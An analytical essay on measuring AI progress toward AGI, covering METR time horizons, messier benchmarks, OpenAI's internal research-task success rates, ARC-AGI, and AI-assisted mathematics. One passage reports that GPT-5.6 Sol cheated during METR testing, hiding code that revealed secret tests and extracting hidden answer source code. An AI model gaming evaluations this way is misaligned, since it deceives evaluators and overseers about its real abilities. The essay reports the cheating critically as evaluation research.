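The human completion times are the hardest part of the method to defend. METR's testers start with no knowledge of the code they work on, and METR thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would need. Naam says an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the testers are a very small, biased sample drawn from METR's own peers, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

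A bias in the other direction comes from METR averaging only the successful attempts. If two people finish a task in three hours and a third gives up after eight, METR records the task's length as three hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data on 29 November and found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28–47%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by the typical difference between testers, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

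The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are twice what they should be, every model's horizon is too, and the growth rate stays the same. Witkin's criticism therefore weakens the claim that a given model does "12 hours" of human work much more than the claim that horizons double every few months. An error that varied with task length, however, would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have used stronger testers for harder tasks and has asked METR for the data to check. If so, the recorded lengths of the hardest tasks are too short by ordinary standards, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports.

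Human completion time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the chance that a model with ability a solves a task of difficulty b is 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))). This formula doesn't include human time, so Fithian could fit a flexible curve (a spline) to see how difficulty for an AI changes with the time a person needs.

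For most task lengths, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. But between 2 and 30 minutes it hardly rises. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of these tasks may take people longer only because there is more to type or read, which adds little difficulty for an AI.

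Leading models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and o1, at 40 minutes, so some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may reflect the scale rather than the models. The scale doesn't explain the growth since then. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose 18-fold in 14 months, or one doubling every 3.4 months. Because the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, the doubling time could be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.8 months, but that whole range is shorter than the original seven months.

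A model can also raise its score without doing the task. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

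METR's estimate for this model ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted these attempts. Counting them as failures lowers the estimate and may underrate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks legitimately without the shortcut, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the gap between 11 and 270 hours is more than 16 months of progress, far more than the gap between one release and the next.

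METR thinks the wording of the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, and reviewers can count only the cheating they notice. As tasks get longer and reviewers have more to read, undetected cheating could inflate the measured horizons of the best models most. Finding a flaw in a test takes skill, but even a skilled agent is less useful to a company that needs a week of work done if it looks for ways around its instructions.

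### What a week-long horizon would imply about AGI

At METR's latest doubling time, the 50% horizon would grow from 16 hours to 40 hours, about a working week, in less than five months. Suppose METR measures a 40-hour horizon, with little cheating and reliable data on how long the tasks take people. The agent could then complete, about half the time, a self-contained software task that would take a new recruit or a freelancer a week. It would have to notice its own errors, keep track of what it had tried, and carry out a plan over thousands of steps. That would be strong evidence against the idea that language models inevitably go off track on long tasks.

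It would also mean that most office work is no longer too long for agents, since few of the separate tasks in a normal job take more than a week. Marcus points out that software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years, but people usually complete these in many shorter pieces, with someone checking between them. An agent could work the same way if it could divide the project sensibly. METR's tasks don't test whether it can, because they are already specified.

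A 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks is much weaker evidence of what an agent can do in other kinds of work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Marcus gives the example of watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. An agent with a 40-hour horizon in software would manage only 24-minute tasks in a field where its horizon was a hundred times shorter. But METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, and if the horizon there also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 40 hours in about two years. Whether a short horizon in some field means a delay or a lasting obstacle therefore depends on how fast it grows, which is harder to measure where no program can score the results.

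Even within software, METR's tasks are easier to hand over to an agent than most of an experienced employee's work. They involve no colleagues, require no knowledge of earlier decisions, and have few limits on resources and few penalties for mistakes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed only 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, although leading models had passed that length on METR's suite a year earlier.

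The horizon also doesn't measure whether an agent gets better at a job with experience. METR's six attempts at each task are independent, so the agent has no memory of earlier attempts. A model could reach a one-month horizon and still be no better at a job in its second month than in its first, which is the weakness Patel sees in current models.

The time horizon is most useful for judging the argument that AI will automate AI research and so find whatever is still missing for AGI. METR built its suite from software and machine-learning tasks, which make up most of an AI company's technical work. Agents with a week-long horizon could take over substantial pieces of that work if someone specified them well and could check the results. Such a horizon wouldn't be evidence that the agents could choose which experiments were worth spending a week on.

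## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work and judgement

METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. For example, an agent might have to make a slow piece of software run in under two seconds without changing its output. The agent has all the files it needs, can quickly time each attempt, and can check whether it has succeeded.

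At a company, the same job may start with a complaint that the website is slow. An engineer has to find out which customers have the problem, trace the delay to a database that another team runs, and learn from a colleague that last year's attempt to speed it up lost some orders. She then has to decide whether a faster website is worth that risk, and may wait weeks to learn whether she was right. Lee adds that the goals of such work can change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good.

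The benchmark version of a task leaves out most of the investigation and decision-making, and its quick feedback lets the agent correct mistakes that might go unnoticed at a company. Reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of feedback, so benchmarks tend to contain the tasks on which training works best. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attached a similar warning to its November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, because the underlying index measures tasks that are easy to verify.

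Even in programming, a fix can pass a benchmark's tests and still have faults. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief summary of METR's research, reports that maintainers of software projects rejected half of the fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, citing code quality and broken conventions. The rejected fixes weren't necessarily worthless, since maintainers also send back many first attempts by human programmers, who then revise them. But the benchmark's success rate was about twice the share of fixes that a project would have accepted without changes.

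### Benchmarks with messier tasks

Some newer benchmarks require the agent to find the information it needs. On 2 November, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which covers eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. Under30CEO describes a finance task set in a mock private-equity deal, in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million and the model has to find the relevant facts in some 2,000 files. By contrast, OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of professional tasks, includes every necessary detail in the prompt.

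Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall score on GDPx, at 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. The score is the average share of tasks a model passes in a single attempt, so nearly correct work may get no credit. If a task requires ten findings and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will pass only 11% of such tasks. At 95% accuracy per finding, it would pass 60%. A model that scores 12% may therefore do most of each job correctly, and its score could rise quickly. But for someone buying a company, a report with two wrong findings out of ten may save little time, because a person has to check all ten to find the two errors.

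Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so part of the shortfall reflects what developers allow their models to do, though the filters can't explain the zeros in finance and law.

ShellBench tests more ordinary errands. Its creators, from the OpenClaw Foundation, Hugging Face, Berkeley and elsewhere, drew on more than ten million anonymised interactions with AI agents. The agent works with emails, calendars, receipts and chats, some of which are out of date or phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it succeeded on all three identical runs for fewer than half of the tasks.

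Many of the failures came from not noticing something. In one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of attempts. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of attempts. About a tenth of the attempts that reached broadly the right result still broke at least one safety requirement, so they would have passed a benchmark that scored only the result.

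Scores also depended on the harness. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in the Pi harness but lost to it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code, an 18-point gap that suggests engineers could remove some of these failures without a new model. ShellBench didn't test some of the companies' own consumer products, which may do better.

### OpenAI's and Google's own research tasks

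AI companies can directly observe how agents do real work, because their own researchers use them all day. On 18 November, OpenAI reported that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

These rates depend on how OpenAI judges success. For its September report, OpenAI sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The November report used an updated method, according to Ramez Naam's November essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*.

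Leaving out uncertain cases can change a success rate substantially. If 30 of every 100 tasks had an uncertain outcome, a 46% success rate would apply only to the other 70, and the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The uncertain cases probably include much of the work that is hardest to check, so even OpenAI's figures may over-represent the kind of task that benchmarks contain.

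In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI describes the successes in its November report as autonomous, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The interventions help explain how OpenAI could claim in September to have an AI "research intern" that handles some tasks lasting a few days, since OpenAI defines the intern as working under a person's direction.

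Success rates varied widely by type of work. OpenAI gives some rates for broad categories and others for particular tasks. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Work | Level of detail | Success rate |
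|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Particular task | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | Particular task | 72% |
| Communication | Broad category | 69% |
| Analysis | Broad category | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | Broad category | 43% |
| Launching training runs | Particular task | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | Particular task | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | Particular task | 25% |

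Code for serving models comes last, even though an engineer can check it by running it and measuring its speed, so ease of checking isn't all that matters. Such code may score badly because it has to fit a large system that changes constantly, which means the agent needs context that no prompt contains. These tasks may also be longer, since a breakdown by type of work doesn't necessarily compare tasks of equal length. Communication may score well partly because people accept an adequate summary more readily than an almost working program.

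The low rate for building training and evaluation environments matters most for the argument that AI will automate AI research. Developers need these environments for reinforcement learning, and someone has to design them so that a model can't score well without doing the task. An agent that monitors training runs saves researchers time, but it doesn't build the environments the next model learns from.

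Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Naam reads it as showing that Google's models reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes. The chart covers a single period, so it doesn't show growth.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark trends

Naam, a technology writer, puts the corresponding figure at OpenAI at about 16 minutes. He then compares the horizons at OpenAI and Google with what benchmarks would have predicted. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Applying this relationship to the newest models gives horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer than the horizons at those companies. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the two companies' horizons by more than a hundredfold.

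He concludes that the familiar charts do not describe real work accurately, and that the gap is growing. The second claim matters more for AGI forecasts, because a constant gap would only delay the result. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap equals about 18 months of progress.

Naam adjusts OpenAI's success rates upwards because OpenAI would record a failure even if the task was ambiguous or impossible, or if one of the agent's tools broke. This gives a longer horizon than the raw data would. If, for example, a tenth of the tasks at every length were impossible, OpenAI's 46% success rate would rise to 51% when only possible tasks are counted, and its 35% would rise to 39%. Naam says his adjustments don't change the overall conclusions much.

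It is less clear whether ambiguous tasks should be removed from OpenAI's data, because resolving ambiguity is part of a researcher's job. A good assistant asks what a vague request means. Removing all ambiguous tasks would make the data more like a benchmark and hide some of the difference that Naam wants to measure.

A larger correction concerns whose working speed the task times reflect. Naam accepts that experts are up to ten times faster than METR's testers. If that is right and OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, a task OpenAI puts at 16 minutes could take a METR tester up to 160 minutes. With a tenfold difference, the gaps would shrink to about 3.3-fold for OpenAI and 4.1-fold for Google, equivalent to six to seven months of progress. The difference may be smaller, though, and OpenAI's estimates may not assume an expert who already knows the code.

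The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain, since it extrapolates a relationship from older models to newer ones. The longest 80% horizon on Naam's version of METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times the figure for OpenAI, and the tenfold correction would remove nearly all the difference. Mythos dates from early 2026 and comes from another company, so a fair comparison with October's models would probably leave a larger gap.

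Changes in which tasks staff give to agents can distort the trend in either direction. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise in success may come from researchers choosing different tasks. If researchers learn what agents are good at and give them more of that work, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. But researchers also become more ambitious, and in September OpenAI said that its researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often. If agents improved from 40% to 60% on routine tasks and from 10% to 30% on difficult ones, while the share of difficult tasks grew from a fifth to three fifths, the overall success rate would rise only from 34% to 42%, despite a 20-point improvement on both kinds of task. Sorting tasks by length corrects for a shift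 to longer tasks, but not for a shift to harder tasks of the same length.

OpenAI's two pairs of figures allow a rough test of Naam's claim about growth. The horizons below come from taking each range at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's S-shaped curve through each month's two success rates.

| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
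| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row agrees with Naam, who finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. But this row is sensitive to small changes in the data, because it extends the curve to tasks a tenth as long as the ones the curve is based on. Changing October's 35% by one point either way would move the 80% horizon to 13 or 20 minutes. Naam's estimate is 16 minutes even after he adjusted it upward, so agents probably do somewhat worse on short tasks than the curve implies.

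Such changes barely affect the 50% row, and its doubling time of five months doesn't fit with slow progress. That is slower than METR's latest 3.6 months but faster than its original seven. If the five-month and 3.6-month rates both continued, the gap between benchmark tasks and OpenAI's at 50% success would roughly double each year. Naam is right that the gap has been growing, but the length of the work agents complete about half the time has also been growing quickly.

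Which row matters depends on how long results take to check. A researcher who can see at a glance that an experiment has failed loses little when half the attempts fail, so the 50% row is the relevant one. At that row's pace, agents would reach week-long tasks of this kind around the middle of 2028. If every result takes an hour to check, failures waste much more time, and the 80% row describes the benefit better. Seven months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, can't support a firm forecast for either row.

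### Tests of judgement

OpenAI's researchers still choose most of the tasks they delegate, so success rates are weak evidence of whether agents could choose well themselves. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR addressed this question with tasks that have no simple right answer. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

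Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models fell short of human performance on the philosophical arguments. METR designs evaluations itself, so its staff are well placed to judge, though they may also be exacting. A verdict of "useful" or "not useful" can also hide progress, because the designs could improve a good deal before any was worth running. Sayash Kapoor, whose work with Narayanan argues for slow adoption of AI, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

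AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a "shadow evaluation" in which Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a whole research project in July 2026. The team found two unpublished AI papers and asked their authors to write down the main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation to answer the same questions and write their own papers. The agents couldn't have seen the answers in training or found them online, and the people judging their work had already spent months on the problem.

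The original authors clearly rejected both papers. Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. Within a day they had given up their most ambitious aims, and neither fundamentally changed course after that. Both stopped with over half of their budget for model use unspent.

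The agents' own AI reviews identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and continuing in the same direction. This differs from the verification gap in earlier tests, where agents often failed to recognise which of their answers was right. A better checker alone would not have fixed the papers, because the agents made poor use of the criticism they already had.

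Two projects are a very small sample, and the study predates GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to a reasonable alternative. Some of the failures look easier to fix than others. A harness could enforce a rule about how long to explore or stop an agent from finishing early, but it is harder to see how to tell an agent that a promising idea deserves another three days.

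TasteVal had a more favourable result, with Opus 5.5 needing less experimental computation than human experts. One likely reason is that the model had a set problem and a numerical score that showed whether its last idea had worked. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, and whether a disappointing result meant that the idea was wrong or the data were bad. The newer model may also account for some of the difference. Rerunning the shadow evaluations with Opus 5.5 would help to separate the two explanations.

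METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest with a clear score, in which people try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agents started from the contest's 78th record, set in March 2026, which volunteers had already highly optimised. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that, with up to $10,000 to spend per run, GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original. The clear score let the agents find real but small gains, even after people had searched thoroughly for improvements.

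OpenAI's staff describe a similar division of labour. Infobae reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the company's latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But they attributed most of the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra and Astra 6.2 to people. Some complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that needed close review before anyone scaled it up.

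Pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For Astra 6.2, which OpenAI released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a modification. These are the recollections of a few employees, and it is often hard to say who had an idea in a long conversation. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One pretraining researcher thought he was still better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that he was not at all confident this would last.

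## Whether current systems handle novelty and learn from experience

Models may have poor research taste because they can't handle novelty or learn from experience, the two abilities sceptics most often say they lack. If models can only recombine material from their training data, or can't improve with practice, more time and better harnesses won't make them good researchers.

### The ARC-AGI tests

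Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 so that no system could pass it by remembering answers. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with red. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, a handful of examples is too few for statistical learning, and the organisers keep the scored puzzles private. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

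The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Scores stayed around or below that level until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and bigger pretraining runs barely helped. Scores rose when systems adapted to each puzzle. Test-time training, which briefly trains a model on a puzzle's examples before it answers, reached 53.5% in the 2024 contest. OpenAI's o1 and o3 instead reasoned at length without changing their parameters.

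ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes. The best contest entry that year scored 24%. The Decoder reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on the original ARC-AGI test. Contest entries run under tight limits on computation, so the 24% and 90.4% scores aren't directly comparable.

ARC Prize doubts that reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles explains all of this. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. The foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of numbers, called 3 green and 6 magenta. Those colours match the test's colour code, which the prompt never mentioned. This suggests that the training data included many ARC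 puzzles, but it doesn't show that the model knew the answers to private puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and gets no instructions, not even a goal. It must discover by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning, and in later levels it must combine what it learned in earlier ones. There are 25 public games for demonstration and 110 harder private ones, designed to use different mechanics. To check that two games were really different, the designers tested whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

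ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

The score measures how quickly the player learns. If a good human player needs h actions to complete a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

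(h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above the human standard. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels, an agent that matches people on the first four and fails the last scores 67%.

When the benchmark was released, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, at 0.50%. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports that the best verified score on 30 June was only 1.5%. Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own context management.

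### What the harness contributes

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses, both of which ARC Prize ran at several levels of reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and OpenAI's software condenses the history when it gets too long (compaction).

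| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. In the Standard column, no effort oddly beats low effort, possibly because a model without hidden reasoning has to think in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

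OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and adding compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that the effect is large.

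Whether such a gain should be credited to the model depends on what the harness adds. In one of ARC Prize's early tests, a harness built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The engineers had supplied the strategy in that harness. The adapter, by contrast, contains nothing about the games and only lets the system keep its own thoughts, as the human testers could. According to Noqta, Chollet makes much the same distinction, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings that any customer can use.

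The adapter score is therefore the better guide to what an agent built on Astra can do, and the Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. Much of the press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% adapter score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% Standard score. The makers of Strands Agents, an agent toolkit, report 99.95% for Opus 5 with their harness, against its official 30.16%. These scores are probably not comparable either, because ARC Prize keeps the official games private and the makers presumably used the easier public ones.

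Astra also learned the games quickly. With the adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even once AI could finish the games. A model that mastered new kinds of game with as little practice as a person would count against Chollet's view, and Astra comes close to doing so.

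It falls short for two reasons. First, the score counts moves but not the computation used for each one. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers at most about $18 a game. Second, OpenAI had been studying the benchmark since at least July, and outsiders can't tell whether it trained Astra on similar games, the shortcut that ARC Prize suspects in the earlier versions.

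ARC Prize calls the result a "step-function change" but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite way to win, so a system could master all of them and still fail at a job where nobody agrees on the goal.

### Discoveries in mathematics

An unsolved problem gives a stronger guarantee against memorisation than a private puzzle, because no one has an answer to leak. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes an AI model's answer to a question posed by Paul Erdős as the first historically significant proof to come from such a model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem. Human mathematicians improved on the result within weeks, and related techniques soon solved other problems.

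Such successes don't show how often models fail, because companies rarely say how many problems they tried. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that measures failures too. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked 68 that were open in August 2026 and he considered difficult and important. Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computation, 72 hours and no internet access. It had to write its proof in Lean so that a computer could check it.

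GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture with a counterexample for $218 and proved another for $247, each in about 15 or 16 hours. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with bigger budgets, which raised the number of solved problems to five. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 in total. As with METR's tasks, success depended more on the problem than on luck. Astra solved the original two in every attempt, six out of six and four out of four, while all 172 attempts at problems outside those five failed.

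Requiring proofs in Lean makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the paper could cite. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, counting solutions by anyone and by any method. Many of those solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Astra's 3% therefore fairly measured what $300 bought in August, but it didn't give a good indication of what a company could do by October with an undisclosed budget.

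### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part ½. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November, and the case for its correctness is very strong. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why the maintainers of both accepted it a day later. Dozens of people had rebuilt the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem is Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

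Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his own checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, though not the broader versions. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some of Sutherland's repeat checks were still running on 22 November, but none had found a fault. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved that day. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, so it can't award the $1 million prize before late 2028.

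How much of the work was human is much less certain. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method counts points by building a polynomial that vanishes several times at each of them. If a polynomial of degree D vanishes m times at each of N points, then N can be at most D/m. Stepanov used derivatives to show that the polynomial vanishes m times, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so the new proof replaces them with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts.

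Press accounts of Alpöge's four-page note differ over who thought of the chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* says Alpöge found it and Claude worked out how long it had to be. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) says he directed the work to the right setting and Claude supplied the chain. Both quote him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He also warned that his description of Claude's parts came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense".

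Anyone can check the proof, but the only account of the collaboration comes from Alpöge, an employee of Anthropic, whose shares had started trading the day before. That is a reason to be careful about how much credit to give the AI. A separate proof of the generalised hypothesis, by humans alone, came out on the same day and was still under review in late November, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). If it is correct, mathematicians were able to prove the result without AI at about the same time.

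The Erdős runs are better evidence of what a model can discover alone, because nobody helped Astra once an attempt had begun. Claude has also worked with very little help, though on mathematics that people already understood. Anthropic says that in August Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days, and that people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line goal.

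Formal verification let mathematicians accept a result that nobody had read. A version of the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge didn't publish it. His August announcement about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, by contrast, came with a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. Quanta Magazine quoted the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid describing the paper as "so poorly written". Without a formal proof, experts have to struggle through such a paper to check whether it is right.

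A checker also makes it safe to rewrite a proof by machine, since it can confirm that each shorter version is still valid. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But the checker doesn't show why the theorem is true. Michael Rubinstein has published a draft guide to the methods, and mathematicians may need much longer to understand them properly than it took to check the proof.

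### What mathematics shows about other fields

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that current reasoning models can automate a field if they know it well and get exact feedback on whether their answers are right. On this view, success in mathematics is weak evidence that models can automate law or management until someone has collected the data and built ways to check answers in those fields.

It is too pessimistic about AI's ability to generate ideas. A proof checker can only reject bad steps, so Astra had to come up with the steps of its Erdős proofs itself. That ability could well carry over to fields without a checker.

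Failed attempts won't be as easy to reject in fields where results can't be checked automatically. Astra made 192 attempts on Epoch AI's problems, of which 14 succeeded, and Lean made it easy to separate the successes from the failures. If each attempt had instead produced a plausible argument in words that took an expert a week to judge, finding the 14 good ones would have taken nearly four years. A 7% success rate would be even harder to use in medicine, where judging an idea can take a clinical trial.

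Some questions outside mathematics are also hard to answer but easy to check. According to AI Forecast Ledger, a history professor reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra took 22 minutes to identify the creator of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808, and in the process found a new archival source, which a historian can look up. This is a single success with no count of failures, but it suggests that the useful distinction is between answers people can confirm quickly and answers they can't, and many fields contain both.

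### Three ways to learn from experience

A system can keep what it learns from experience in three places. Its context window, the text a model can take in at once, holds a lesson only until the session ends. Stored notes can carry the lesson into later sessions. Further training can put it into the model's weights (parameters), where it lasts and takes up no room in the context. Niu and colleagues count outside memory as part of a system's state, so by their definition an agent that keeps useful notes has learned something, even though its weights haven't changed.

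The best current systems learn fast within a session. ARC-AGI-3 tests this directly, since a player has to learn the rules by playing, and Astra needed about half as many actions as a typical successful tester. AlphaStar, by contrast, had 60,000 years of practice.

Pretraining is still very inefficient by human standards. Someone who read 300 words a minute for 16 hours a day would read about three billion words in 30 years. The 20 to 30 trillion tokens of public text in LeCun's calculation are roughly 5,000 to 7,000 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, because the model learns about far more subjects than any reader. Still, a single figure for "data efficiency" is misleading, because a model can need thousands of times more text than a person to acquire its general knowledge and then fewer moves than a person to learn a new game. For learning on the job, efficiency at new tasks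 matters more, provided that the model retains what it learns.

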